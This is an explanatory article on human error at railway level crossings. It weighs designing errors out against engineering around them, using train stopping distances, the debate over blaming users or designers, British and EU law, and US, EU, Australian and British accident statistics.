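# Human error at railway level crossings: designing it out or engineering around it

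## How a level crossing works and who can make a mistake there

A level crossing, or grade crossing in American English, is where a road or path crosses a railway at the same height. The simplest kind has a stile, a sign and a few boards between the rails. The most complex has lights, sirens, barriers across the full width of the road and a detector that scans the surface for anything left behind. Trains and road users must use the same few metres of ground at different times, so a person or device has to determine whether the way is clear for each traverse (one passage over the crossing by one user).

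People make ordinary mistakes at level crossings. A van driver glances at a phone and misses the red lights. A signaller, the railway worker who controls the signals and at some crossings the barriers, forgets about a train. Safety engineers disagree about whether to design such errors out or engineer around them.

Designing out an error means removing the opportunity to make it. A bridge does this by leaving drivers with no decision to make about trains. Engineering around an error means accepting that somebody will make it and stopping it from causing harm. Crossings with barriers across the whole road rely on the interlocking, the part of the signalling system that prevents unsafe combinations of signals, points and barriers. If the signaller presses the button to raise the barriers when a train is seconds away, the interlocking keeps them down.

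The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, asks companies both to prevent errors and to "develop error tolerant systems". *Principles for managing level crossing safety* (2021), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), ranks eliminating the crossing first. Engineering controls such as automatic warnings and obstacle detectors come next, and signs and instructions come last because they depend so heavily on the user. Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's track, agrees that elimination comes first. Its *Level crossing safety* describes closure as the only way to remove the risk entirely, but concedes that the communities a crossing serves often cannot do without it.

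The two strategies are not always as easy to separate as in the examples of the bridge and the button. ORR tells designers to use engineering controls "to remove the risk of human error", and its example is an interlocking that prevents any change to the crossing equipment once a signal has cleared for a train. The interlocking removes the consequence of the error, but the signaller can still press the wrong button. This matters when equipment fails, because staff may then have to use an override, a control that bypasses the interlocking, and pressing the same button may open the road.

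### Why the train cannot give way

A train cannot swerve as a road vehicle can, and it stops slowly because its steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. In *Railway level crossings*, a report for the European Commission, Kamphuis (2021) gives this as the reason the train always has priority.

A train travelling at 100 mph covers 44.7 metres every second. If its brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second each second (1 m/s²), it takes 44.7 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is half its starting speed, or 22.35 metres per second, so it travels 22.35 × 44.7 metres, almost exactly 1 kilometre, before stopping. In general, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so a train going twice as fast needs four times the distance.

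Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, gives official stopping distances for a diesel commuter train on flat track with good grip. From 70 mph, the train needs 544 metres with the full service brake, the strongest normal application, and 408 metres with the emergency brake. These distances imply decelerations of about 0.9 and 1.2 m/s², so 1 m/s² is a fair figure. At the same rates, stopping from 100 mph would take roughly 1,100 and 830 metres, so a kilometre is a reasonable middle value.

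Network Rail's *Survey reveals young adults underestimate power and speed of trains* (2026) puts an emergency stop from 80 mph at around a mile, much longer than the 530 to 710 metres that the 2002 rates would give. A mile implies a deceleration of only 0.4 m/s². The press release doesn't specify the type of train or the state of the rails. A heavy freight train, wet leaves or the driver's reaction time would each lengthen the stop, and a safety campaign has an incentive to round up. The difference matters little for a car stuck on the rails, because even 530 metres is far beyond the distance at which a train driver could count on spotting an obstacle.

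The design rules for crossings leave a train driver little time to stop for an obstruction. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Level Crossings* (2011), since replaced but still the fullest account of these rules, allows trains to run at up to 100 mph over crossings with automatic half-barriers. It sets a minimum of 27 seconds between the first amber light and the train's arrival. A train at 100 mph covers 1.2 kilometres in that time and needs 1 kilometre to stop. With the minimum warning, its driver would have less than five seconds after the first amber light to see an obstruction more than a kilometre ahead and brake. If a car stalls on the rails any later than that, the train will reach it.

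Trains can give way at a crossing if they run slowly enough. From 10 mph, at the same braking rate, a train stops in 10 metres. The Office of Rail Regulation sets 10 mph as the limit for open crossings, which have only road signs. At other crossings, the lights work automatically and the approaching train driver must check that they are working and that the road is clear. The limit there is at most 56 mph, and a train at that speed needs a little over 300 metres to stop. Few main lines could run their whole service at such speeds. On a fast line, the railway must either hold the train back with a signal or keep people off the rails, long before the driver can see the crossing.

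### Who decides that it is safe to cross

Engineers classify level crossings as passive or active. Passive crossings give no automatic warning, so users must look and listen for trains. Active crossings use lights, sounds, barriers or gates to warn or stop users when a train is coming.

At a passive footpath crossing, the railway is responsible for making sure that a train comes into view early enough, and the walker decides when it is safe to cross. There is a stile or a self-closing gate on each side and a sign at what the Office of Rail Regulation calls the decision point, a spot at least 2 metres from the nearest rail where a person can safely stop and decide.

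User-worked crossings mostly serve farms and other private land. The user opens the gates, drives over and closes them again. Where the view along the track is good enough, the user also decides when to cross. Where the view is too short, or where a farmer regularly moves animals across, the railway may install a telephone to the signaller, who then makes the decision, usually without being able to see the crossing, the vehicle or the caller. ORR's *Level crossings*, the regulator's current strategy document, still classes this arrangement as passive because no equipment at the crossing reacts to a train. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between a passenger train and an agricultural trailer at Nordan Farm* (2026) describes a crossing where safety depended solely on the signaller's decision, with no engineered safeguard to back it up.

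Some footpath and user-worked crossings have miniature stop lights, small red and green lamps that the approaching train operates. These crossings count as active, and the user only has to check the lamp and obey it.

At an automatic half-barrier crossing, the train sets off the warning as it passes a point on the track. Amber lights show, then flashing red ones, and a barrier comes down across the entry side of the road on each approach. The exit side stays open so that a vehicle already on the crossing can get out. The road user decides whether to stop, and nobody checks that the crossing is empty before the train arrives. The Office of Rail Regulation therefore lists this type as "unprotected", despite its lights, siren and barriers. In its guide, a crossing counts as protected only if trains have no authority to pass over it until the road is closed and someone or something has checked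 that the crossing is clear. The regulator warns that at unprotected crossings a train will probably be unable to stop for anyone still on the rails.

At a signaller-controlled full-barrier crossing, the barriers close the whole width of the road. The signaller then checks from a window or on closed-circuit television that nobody is inside and confirms this on the control panel. The train can receive a signal to proceed only after this confirmation. Road users still have to obey the lights while the barriers come down, but they do not have to judge where the train is. In a newer version, an obstacle detector makes the check instead of the signaller.

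### Protecting signals and interlocking

The interlocking enforces the signaller's check through the protecting signal, the railway signal that holds trains back from a crossing until it is closed to the road. The signaller cannot clear this signal, meaning change it from Stop to proceed, until the barriers are fully down and the signaller has pressed a separate control to confirm that the crossing is clear. Once the signal is cleared, the barriers cannot rise until the train has gone over the crossing, or until the signal is back at Stop and there is no longer a risk from a train that was already too close to obey it. Engineers call this second condition approach locking. The same logic applies to the rest of the railway. According to railwaysignalling.eu's *Railway Interlocking*, once a train has a signal to proceed, every movable device on its route stays locked until the train has passed,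 or until the signaller has withdrawn the signal and enough time has gone by for the train to stop.

An interlocking registers the positions of barriers and signals but does not detect what is on the road between them. If the signaller overlooks a car on the screen and confirms that the crossing is clear, every condition is met and the signal can clear. The interlocking also controls the signal, not the train, so a train driver who passes a signal at Stop may still reach the crossing. For that case, the Office of Rail Regulation wants the road lights at a full-barrier crossing to go straight to flashing red, without the usual amber. The barriers should stay up, because a falling arm could strike somebody or trap them on the rails.

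### The people and their errors

Road users, here including walkers, riders and farmers as well as motorists, are the people most often at a crossing, but railway staff can also make mistakes. The signaller can misjudge where a train is or open the wrong crossing. The train driver can pass a protecting signal at danger, or fail to brake in time at a crossing that the driver has to check by eye. A maintainer can let a hedge block walkers' view of the line, or leave a warning circuit disconnected after a test.

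Designers also make errors, which last longest and make other people's errors more likely. ORR warns that designers know their own equipment so well that they may overestimate how obvious it is to a stranger. For example, ORR noticed that the phonetic alphabet (Alpha, Bravo, Charlie) appears at some user-worked crossings with telephones. Railway staff learn it in training, but a tractor driver trying to make the call has no reason to know it. Road layout can do the same harm on a larger scale. Kamphuis mentions crossings with a sharp bend just beyond the rails, where a long lorry that fails to make the turn has to manoeuvre with its trailer still on the track.

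Safety specialists also sort errors by the mental process behind them. HSE starts with slips and lapses, which are unintended. A signaller who means to lower the barriers at one crossing but presses the control for the next one along has made a slip. A signaller who forgets about a train they knew of ten minutes earlier, and gives a farmer who calls permission to cross, has had a lapse. Both happen in familiar tasks that people do without much thought, and HSE states that training cannot eliminate them. Better design can make them rarer and limit their consequences.

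A mistake is an intended action that rests on a wrong judgement or belief. For example, a walker waits for a train to pass, believes the line is clear and steps out in front of a second train that the first had hidden. HSE relies chiefly on training to prevent mistakes. A crossing differs from a factory in this respect, because the railway can train its signallers but not a visitor who uses a footpath only once.

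The last category is violations, which are deliberate breaches of a rule, whether or not the person expected any harm. For example, a motorist sees and understands the red lights but steers round the half-barrier through the open exit side. According to HSE, workplace violations are seldom malicious and mostly come from wanting to get the job done. A driver who goes round the barrier because they are late for work probably has a similar motive.

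These categories can look identical to an observer. A car on the wrong side of a lowered half-barrier may have a driver who gambled, or one who, as Kamphuis notes, was driving on the wrong side of the road by mistake and so met no barrier in time. A camera and a fine might deter the first driver but would not help the second. HSE adds that people often take a mistake for a violation when the cause was poor training, and that some failures fit more than one category. RAIB (2011), writing about automatic crossings with lights but no barriers, wanted the railway to find out what leads to deliberate risk-taking and what leads to genuine error at each crossing, so that it could choose suitable measures. A bridge makes that inquiry unnecessary because it removes the opportunity for all four kinds of error. An interlocking blocks a signaller's slips and lapses equally well, but it does not stop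 a motorist from driving round a barrier.

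## The argument over who must answer for predictable mistakes

A motorist who steers round a lowered half-barrier breaks the law, but the engineer who left the exit side open knew that some motorists would do it. Either could have prevented a resulting collision. In a debate that began with aircraft cockpits, safety specialists have argued for some eighty years about whether users or designers should have to prevent such accidents.

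### Pilots who moved the wrong control

In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, when an alarming number of B-17 bombers were crashing on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Chapanis noticed that the landing flaps and the landing gear had identical switches side by side. A pilot who meant to raise the flaps after touching down could easily raise the wheels instead. Chapanis gave the controls different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) notes that conventional aircraft still have controls of this kind. Different shapes make the slip rarer but do not design it out, because a pilot in a hurry can still grab the wrong knob. A lock that holds the wheels down while the aircraft's weight is on them would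 engineer around the slip.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, at the same laboratory, analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. They used the same method in a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They asked pilots to describe an error in detail, then used the accounts to work out better designs. Both titles have "pilot-error" in quotation marks.

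About half of the 460 cases were substitution errors, in which the pilot mistook one control for another. Practically all pilots reported errors, whatever their experience and skill, so it was hard to blame a few bad pilots. Fitts and Jones concluded that equipment designed around human requirements should eliminate a large share of the accidents then classed as pilot error. The accounts were voluntary and excluded pilots who had died, so they cannot show how often an error happens per flight, but they do show competent people making the same error with the same equipment.

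Later researchers asked drivers and computer users adapted versions of the questions. In *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), the categories for control errors applied to these groups better than those for misread instruments, and control errors in cars closely resembled those at computers. A signaller who mistakenly lowers the barriers at the next crossing along makes the same substitution error as the B-17 pilot.

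### Changing the situation instead of the person

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, found a report from the late 1920s in which one of the company's first safety officers said that most accidents were due to human failing, so the company had to persuade people to take more care. Kletz described the report in NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, and added that companies had gone on producing tables that attributed 50% to 90% of accidents to human failing. The tables counted only the failings of the injured worker and fellow workers, not, as Kletz pointed out, those of managers and designers.

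Kletz thought figures attributing accidents to human error were true but useless, "a bit like saying that falls are due to gravity" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz*, 2020). Everybody makes errors, including the managers who decide what to do and the designers who decide how, but the operator comes last and gets the blame. Operators are then told to be more careful, which prevents nothing because nobody is careless on purpose. The phrase "human error" also covers failures that need different remedies. Besides slips and lapses, mistakes and violations, Kletz listed mismatches, where the task is beyond the ability of the person who has to do it. A walker with poor eyesight who has to judge the speed of a distant train may face a mismatch, which a sign cannot fix.

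In *An Engineer's View of Human Error*, Kletz advised managers to see whether they could simplify the task or change the design before they improved the training. He accepted that behavioural programmes can greatly reduce accidents in which people use the wrong tools or leave off protective clothing. But those programmes work on employees whom a manager sees every day, and a railway does not supervise motorists.

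The two sides are usually called the person approach and the system approach, names that come from *Human error*, a paper for doctors by the psychologist James Reason (2000). Under the person approach, unsafe acts come from an individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, and the remedy is a poster, a reprimand or more training. Under the system approach, managers expect errors even in the best organisations and change the conditions in which people work. Reason objected that the person approach separates the act from its surroundings and hides the fact that the best people often make the worst errors, and that similar circumstances provoke similar errors in different people.

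### Sweden makes designers responsible

Kletz and Reason could only advise, but in October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted, by a large majority, a road safety policy called Vision Zero. Its long-term aim is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy grew out of a ministry memorandum of the same year, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, a history from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket).

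Tingvall and Haworth's *Vision Zero* (1999) reproduces the wording on responsibility, under which the system's designers are "always ultimately responsible for the design, operation and use" of the road system, and so for its safety. Road users must follow the rules that the designers set. If users fail to do so because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if people get hurt, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. Because this includes lack of acceptance, the designers must answer even for the driver who knows the rule and rejects it. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* counts vehicle manufacturers, legislators, commercial transport operators and the police among the designers, along with the bodies that run the roads.

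Tingvall and Haworth also noted that, under the older arrangement, most countries have a general rule that road users must behave so as to avoid accidents. After any accident, then, at least one road user has by definition broken the rule, and the authorities can find someone at fault without examining the road.

On ordinary roads, Vision Zero mostly means engineering around error. Its planners assume that crashes will continue and try to keep the forces below what a human body can tolerate. Tingvall and Haworth suggested top speeds of 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians and 50 km/h where cars may hit each other from the side. They accepted that a safe junction might have more crashes than a dangerous one. This approach is hardly possible at a level crossing. A train can travel at 100 mph (161 km/h) and weighs far more than any car, so the railway must either slow its trains drastically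 or keep them apart from road users.

Road authorities in many other countries have adopted the same reasoning under the name of the Safe System approach, in which people will make mistakes, the human body is injured at known levels of force, and designers share responsibility with users. Making the designers' responsibility a legal duty has proved harder. Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*, followed Sweden's attempts to do so between 1997 and 2009. They attributed the failure to conflicting interests, though they thought the idea might still succeed.

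### The case for changing the user

Many people who work on crossing safety think this lets the user off too lightly, and they have good grounds. American motorists have clear instructions. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Safety Fact Sheet* (2019), whose text dates from February 2013, state laws generally require them to slow, yield or stop between 15 and 50 feet from a crossing and to proceed only when it is safe. The FRA adds that a train crew can rarely do anything to avoid a collision. The duty to stop therefore falls on the motorist, who is able to stop.

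Lights and gates do not make drivers obey. About half of US collisions happen at crossings that already have them. In nearly a quarter, the vehicle runs into the side of a train already on the crossing.

*Safety at Passive Grade Crossings*, a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, put the average cost of lights and gates in 1995 at $150,000 per crossing. Installing them at all 96,759 passive crossings on public roads would have cost about $14.5 billion. Federal funding for crossing safety averaged about $153 million a year from 1994 to 2003, so the work would have taken 95 years even if states had spent every dollar on it. Bridges and underpasses averaged $3 million to $5 million each, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2004). Meanwhile, Operation Lifesaver, a non-profit campaign that started in 1972, was warning at least 14 million Americans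 a year about crossings.

A reckless driver also endangers other people. In August 2005 a dump truck driver went round a lowered gate in front of an Amtrak passenger train. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Oversight of Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Accident Reporting* (2005) reports that the driver and his passenger died, 14 people on the train were injured, and the locomotive and four of the seven cars derailed. It seems perverse to tell those 14 people that the road designer, rather than the driver, should have acted differently.

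Defenders of education and enforcement can also cite results. US crossing collisions fell by 85%, from 13,557 in 1978 to just over 2,000 in 2011, while traffic grew. Mississippi doubled its maximum fine for crossing violations to $500 in 2000, and collisions at its public crossings fell from 126 in 1999 to 84 in 2003.

These figures do not separate the effect of persuasion from that of hardware. The Inspector General credited the progress from 1994 to 2003 both to Operation Lifesaver and to the closure of 41,070 crossings and new active warnings at 3,985. Mississippi's drop of a third coincided with other safety measures, and collisions at all US crossings fell by 17% over the same four years. The national total has since stopped falling. Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025) lists 2,264 collisions in 2024.

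### Where the 94% comes from

The case for education has relied on one estimate more than any other. In its fact sheet, FRA estimates that risky driver behaviour or poor judgement causes 94% of collisions and 87% of deaths, and argues that motorists must therefore learn to be safe. The fact sheet gives no source or period, but the figures come from the Inspector General's 2004 audit. The auditors attributed to drivers 31,035 of the 33,153 accidents at public crossings between 1994 and 2003, and 3,556 of the 4,074 deaths.

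The auditors analysed FRA's database of reports submitted by the railroads, without investigating the accidents themselves. They counted what drivers had done, such as failing to stop, driving round lowered gates, driving through the crossing or stopping on it. Of the 2,543 accidents at public crossings in 2003, they attributed 2,368 to drivers' behaviour and another 100 to vehicles that had stalled, got stuck or been left on the rails. The remaining 75 involved pedestrians or had no known cause. No accident that year was therefore attributed to a failed warning, an overgrown view or a badly laid-out road, though some of those with no known cause may have involved one. When the law tells drivers to yield to every train, almost any collision will look like the driver's doing, much as Tingvall and Haworth described.

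In 2005 the Office of Inspector General questioned railroads' collision reports, which attributed more than 90% of collisions to motorists. FRA had not verified the causes. It investigated 9 of the 3,045 collisions in 2004 and did not routinely review police reports or data from locomotive recorders. The railroad is a party to every collision it reports, and it may be at fault. On 3 February 2004 an elderly couple died in a collision at a crossing in Henrietta, New York. A tally of drivers' acts alone would record only that their car failed to stop, but railroad employees had disabled the warning signals a week earlier because of false alarms.

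Many drivers do behave recklessly, and better investigation might well still find some driver error in a large majority of collisions. But driver error covers very different acts. Only 26% of accidents at public crossings happened where there were automatic gates, so drivers weaving round gates cannot have caused more than about a quarter. Another 15,938 accidents happened at passive crossings, where no equipment signals a train. Even if these included every accident that the auditors did not blame on drivers, at least 44% of the driver-caused accidents happened at passive crossings. The NTSB found that at such crossings, the view along the track and the line of the road affect how much a motorist can know about the danger.

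The 2004 audit also contains a sign of the recurring patterns Reason described. The roughly 160,000 public crossings had about 3,300 accidents a year, an average of about 0.021 per crossing. If every crossing had carried that risk, the chance of two or more accidents at one crossing in one year would have been about 0.021² ÷ 2, or 0.00022, and some 350 crossings would have had such a year over a decade. The auditors counted 1,810. Busy roads explain part of the gap, but these were repeated accidents at the same place, generally with different drivers.

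Even if the 94% were exactly right, it would not determine what to do. A collision needs a train, a road across the rails and a driver who goes at the wrong moment, and removing any one of these prevents it. A bridge would prevent all of the 94%. The value of a remedy depends on how many collisions it could affect, what share of those it prevents and what it costs.

The audit's figures allow a rough comparison between engineering and education. FRA estimated that a row of upright panels along the centre of the road, which stops drivers from weaving round the gates, improves safety at a gated crossing by 80%. The panels cost about $15,000 per crossing in 2003. Since gated crossings had 26% of the accidents, panels at all of them might have prevented about a fifth of the total (0.26 × 0.8 = 0.21). To match that, an education campaign would have had to prevent more than one in five of the 94%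 of accidents blamed on drivers (0.21 ÷ 0.94 = 0.22). The 80% comes from one project in North Carolina, so panels may do less elsewhere, but a campaign would still have to be remarkably persuasive to match them.

FRA itself acted on this logic in January 2005, when it ordered railroads to put reflective stickers on rail cars so that motorists could see them better, even though running into the side of a train looks like bad driving.

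### People who prevent accidents

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, two influential writers on safety, object to the practice of counting errors. Dekker treats an error as the starting point for an inquiry, since whatever the person did usually made sense to them at the time. Hollnagel argues that work goes both right and wrong because people keep adjusting to unplanned conditions. Engineers who try to eliminate this variation may also eliminate the adjustments that prevent accidents. Reason also considered people's ability to adapt one of a system's most important safeguards, and Kletz observed that managers may praise an action as initiative when it succeeds but call it a violation when it fails. Much of the academic field had moved the same way by 2021, when *State of science*, a review of sixty years of research on human error, urged specialists to study the failures of whole systems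 instead of individual errors.

Half-barrier crossings illustrate the trade-off because trapped drivers escape through the same open exit that impatient drivers use to get around the barrier. Closing the exit prevents this violation but also removes the escape route, so engineers must find another way to protect anyone trapped on the crossing.

Rescues are hard to weigh against errors because nobody files a report when a driver hears the train in time and waits. The argument that people also prevent accidents has little force against building a bridge, which keeps road users and trains apart. It matters most at the remaining crossings, where people have to improvise when equipment fails.

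Critics of Vision Zero reply that someone must still be accountable. If designers must answer for everything, they say, drivers will feel less responsible and take more risks, and some drivers do offset part of the benefit of a safer crossing by taking less care. Reason's answer was a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Kletz drew that line at choice, so that blame makes sense only when the person could have decided otherwise. The dump truck driver of 2005 had a choice, but the couple at Henrietta may not have known they had one, because the signals were switched off. Even a driver who deserves blame may have gone round a gate where a $15,000 row of panels would have made doing so pointless. A court can punish the driver, and the highway authority can still install the panels.

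### What the law requires of designers

British law puts much of the burden on the railway. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people they do not employ from risks created by their business, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Network Rail owes this duty to a stranger on a footpath crossing as much as to a regular user. The courts interpret "reasonably practicable" to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

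The hierarchy of controls, the order in which safety engineers consider precautions, also has a basis in law. Schedule 1 to the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which follows a European directive of 1989, lists nine principles of prevention. The list begins with avoiding risks, evaluating those that remain and combating them at source. Employers must also adapt work to the individual, replace what is dangerous with something less so, and give collective protection priority over individual protection. Giving instructions to employees comes last. The Schedule does not make the list a strict ranking, but ORR bases its own ranking of level crossing measures on it.

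Lawmakers have dealt with predictable disobedience most explicitly for machines. The European Machinery Directive of 2006 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must include such misuse in their risk assessments. They must first remove or reduce the risks through design, then guard against those that remain, and only then warn users about whatever is left, so they cannot simply forbid a dangerous shortcut in the manual.

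The Directive covers machines, not road traffic, so it does not apply to a motorist's behaviour at a crossing. But ORR, in its guidance for crossings, asks designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable human error and unintended methods of use". It expects people to take the path of least resistance, to lose patience during long waits and try to beat the barriers, and to cross whenever the lights and barriers show that it is safe, whatever is on the railway. A motorist who goes round the barrier still commits an offence, but the railway cannot claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

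ORR takes the same approach in its current strategy for Britain's main line network, which has just under 5,500 crossings. Closure is still the first choice, and assessors must understand how users behave and perceive risk. ORR prefers designs that leave as few decisions as possible to the user. It accepts that closing one crossing may move the risk to another, and that others are better placed to judge local routes and rights of way. Its inspectors are concentrating on passive footpath crossings, user-worked crossings and automatic half-barriers.

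## What the accident figures show

Between April 2013 and March 2023, 52 of the 61 accidental deaths at British main-line crossings happened at the types of crossing that ORR's inspectors concentrate on. The statistical *Appendix* to ORR's strategy lists 34 deaths at passive footpath crossings, 11 at automatic half-barriers and 7 at user-worked crossings with a telephone. Half-barriers make up only 7% of crossings, but 23 of the 67 collisions between trains and road vehicles happened at them, more than at any other type. Sixty-one deaths in ten years is a small number, and which type is most dangerous depends on whether one counts deaths or collisions, and whether one counts them in total, per crossing or per traverse.

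### National totals

In 2024, 750 people died in railway accidents in the European Union, and 191 of them (25.5%) were level crossing users, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). Another 492 were on the tracks without authority, and only 16 were passengers. These totals cover "significant" accidents, which involve a moving rail vehicle and either kill or seriously injure somebody or cause major damage or disruption. They exclude 2,357 suicides, which Eurostat reports separately. Crossing accidents caused 26.5% of the deaths, slightly more than the 25.5% who were crossing users, presumably because people on trains can also die in these accidents.

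Whether crossings are getting safer depends on the starting year. The EU had 345 significant crossing accidents in 2024, 19.4% fewer than in 2021. But UIC (2025), from the International Union of Railways, reported 16% more crossing accidents in 2024 than in 2023, mostly because of a rise at active crossings. The EU and UIC figures do not cover exactly the same railways, but both could be right. Eurostat's total for all railway deaths fell by 39.8% between 2010 and 2024, and ERA (2026), from the EU's rail agency, also describes a long-term decline in accidents and deaths.

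Comparisons between continents are harder. The United States recorded 2,264 crossing collisions in 2024, more than six times the EU's count, but American railroads must report every impact between a train and a road user at a crossing, however slight. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, counted 39 collisions between trains and road vehicles at crossings in the year to June 2024. Five people died, two of them train drivers. That count leaves out pedestrians. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, trains killed 146 pedestrians at crossings between 1997 and 2002, about 60% of the national rail toll. Nelson (2017), in *Level crossings the state of the art*, warned that a country can do well on some measures and badly on others.

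Whether crossing accidents are compared with railway or road totals also affects who treats crossings as a priority. Crossings account for a quarter of railway deaths in the EU. But ATSB's *Fatal Crashes At Level Crossings*, which examined 87 fatal crashes from the late 1980s and the 1990s, found that they made up at most 1% of Australia's fatal road crashes in any year. Nelson thought this small share made it hard to interest highway authorities, although they control the road layout and the signs on the approach.

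In Great Britain, five people died in accidents at main-line crossings in the year to March 2025, four more than the year before. All five were pedestrians, a term that in ORR's *Rail safety* (2025) includes cyclists, horse riders and people on mobility scooters. Four died at footpath crossings and one at an automatic half-barrier, according to the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Trains also hit six road vehicles at crossings that year, but no one inside them died.

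The following year appears to have been worse. Richard Hines, ORR's chief inspector of railways, wrote in the *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025 to 2026 that level crossing risk had increased and that rising deaths showed existing controls were not always working, but he did not give the total number of deaths. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) described investigations into the deaths of a child at Bourneview near Croydon, a young person at Chestnut Grove near Nottingham, an older person at Pewsey in Wiltshire and a van driver at Bax in Kent. Another young person died at Bottesford in early 2026. RAIB thought these deaths illustrated the inherent risk of passive crossings.

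### Deaths per crossing

The table below combines ORR's count of crossings in May 2025 with its accident figures for the ten years to March 2023. The dates do not quite match, so the rates are approximate. ORR lists 44 full-barrier crossings monitored by closed-circuit television, but the list adds up to its stated total of 5,453 only if the number is 444, so the table uses 444.

| Type of crossing | Number | Deaths in ten years | Deaths per 1,000 crossings per year | Vehicle collisions in ten years |
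|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive footpath | 1,798 | 34 | 1.9 | 0 |
| User-worked with telephone | 1,514 | 7 | 0.5 | 18 |
| User-worked without telephone | 286 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Open | 33 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Automatic half-barrier | 404 | 11 | 2.7 | 23 |
| Signaller-controlled barriers with CCTV | 444 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Footpath with miniature stop lights | 167 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| User-worked with miniature stop lights | 259 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
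| All types, including those not listed | 5,453 | 61 | 1.1 | 67 |

Passive crossings make up two thirds of the total and had two thirds of the deaths, so passive and active crossings have the same rate of 1.1 deaths per 1,000 crossings per year. Railways install lights and barriers where traffic is heavy, so an active crossing with the same number of deaths as a footpath crossing may have protected hundreds of times as many people. The equal rates therefore don't show that lights and barriers achieve nothing.

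The 33 open crossings had nine collisions with vehicles. That is nearly five times the rate per crossing at half-barriers, yet nobody died. Trains there are limited to 10 mph, so drivers who fail to give way are much more likely to survive. Open crossings would therefore rank highest by collisions alone but lowest by deaths.

### Deaths per traverse

Dividing deaths by traverses gives the risk to one person crossing once. If 100 half-barrier crossings each have 2,000 traverses a day and 100 passive footpath crossings each have 10, the half-barriers will have 730 million traverses over ten years and the footpaths 3.65 million. At the rates in the table, about three people would die at the half-barriers and two at the footpaths, which is one death per 243 million traverses at the half-barriers and one per 1.8 million at the footpaths. Each traverse of a footpath crossing would therefore be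 about 130 times as dangerous, although fewer people would die there.

*Traverses, delays and fatalities at railway level crossings in Great Britain* (Evans and Hughes, 2019) compares deaths per traverse by type of crossing and type of user. Each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle occupant counts as making a separate traverse, so a car with four people in it makes four. Pedestrians at passive crossings had the highest death rate per traverse. It was about a thousand times the lowest rate, which was for vehicle occupants at railway-controlled crossings, such as those with a signaller and full barriers. Railway-controlled crossings were also about ten times safer than automatic ones.

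Evans and Hughes also estimated how much extra waiting that added safety causes, using the numbers of road users and trains per day and the length of time the road must close for each train. A simple version of the calculation assumes that users arrive evenly through the day and that closures never overlap. If *V* users and *N* trains pass each day and each train closes the road for *T* seconds, the road is shut for *N* × *T* of the day's 86,400 seconds, and *V* × *N* × *T* ÷ 86,400 users have to stop. On average each waits half the closure, so the total delay is *V* × *N* × *T*² ÷ 172,800 seconds. With 2,000 users and 100 trains a day, one-minute closures cause a total delay of 69 minutes a day, and three-minute closures cause nine times as much, more than ten hours.

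Railway-controlled crossings close for longer than automatic ones because the signaller must check the road and clear the signal before the train gets near. Evans and Hughes applied the official British values for lost time and for preventing a death, and found that the time saved by automatic crossings was typically worth more than preventing the additional deaths. Britain has nevertheless kept many railway-controlled crossings, accepting the delays in return for fewer deaths. Evans and Hughes also found that a level crossing adds little risk to a typical car trip but a substantial amount to a typical walk.

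The thousandfold gap doesn't measure the effect of adding lights to a footpath crossing, because one group is on foot and the other in vehicles, and footpath crossings are usually much quieter. In Hughes's doctoral thesis, *Validation of safety risk prediction tools and traffic models for railway level crossings* (2021), collisions per road user fell as the number of users rose. If, for example, collisions grew with the square root of traffic, four times as many users would have twice as many collisions, and the risk to each would halve. A quiet crossing may therefore be more dangerous per traverse than a busy one with identical equipment, possibly because people already waiting warn those who arrive after them.

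The rate per traverse tells a walker how dangerous a crossing is to use. A railway with money for one bridge needs to know how many deaths the bridge would prevent, and that number may be higher at a busy half-barrier crossing than at a footpath that a few people use each week. Choosing sites by the rate per traverse alone would favour bridges that almost nobody would use, but choosing by total deaths alone would leave the few people who depend on a quiet footpath with the highest risk on the network.

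### Small numbers

Two people died at British level crossings in 2019/20 and five in 2020/21, according to ORR. RSSB counted five deaths in 2022/23, one in 2023/24 and five in 2024/25. The 2023/24 death occurred when a train hit a person on a moped at a signaller-controlled crossing with closed-circuit television. RSSB's account of 2024/25 calls that year's five deaths the lowest level in five years, which looks like wording left over from the previous edition.

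A rise from one death a year to five could easily be chance. Suppose the crossings and their users never changed, and deaths occurred independently at a true average of four a year. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, would then give a 9% chance of one death or none in any year and a 37% chance of five or more. A single good or bad year is therefore weak evidence about whether crossings have become safer.

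The Australian figures have the same problem. The share of collisions at passive crossings fell from 47% to 31% in one year, but that could be a difference of only about six collisions. With 39 collisions in total, 31% is about 12 and 47% would be about 18.

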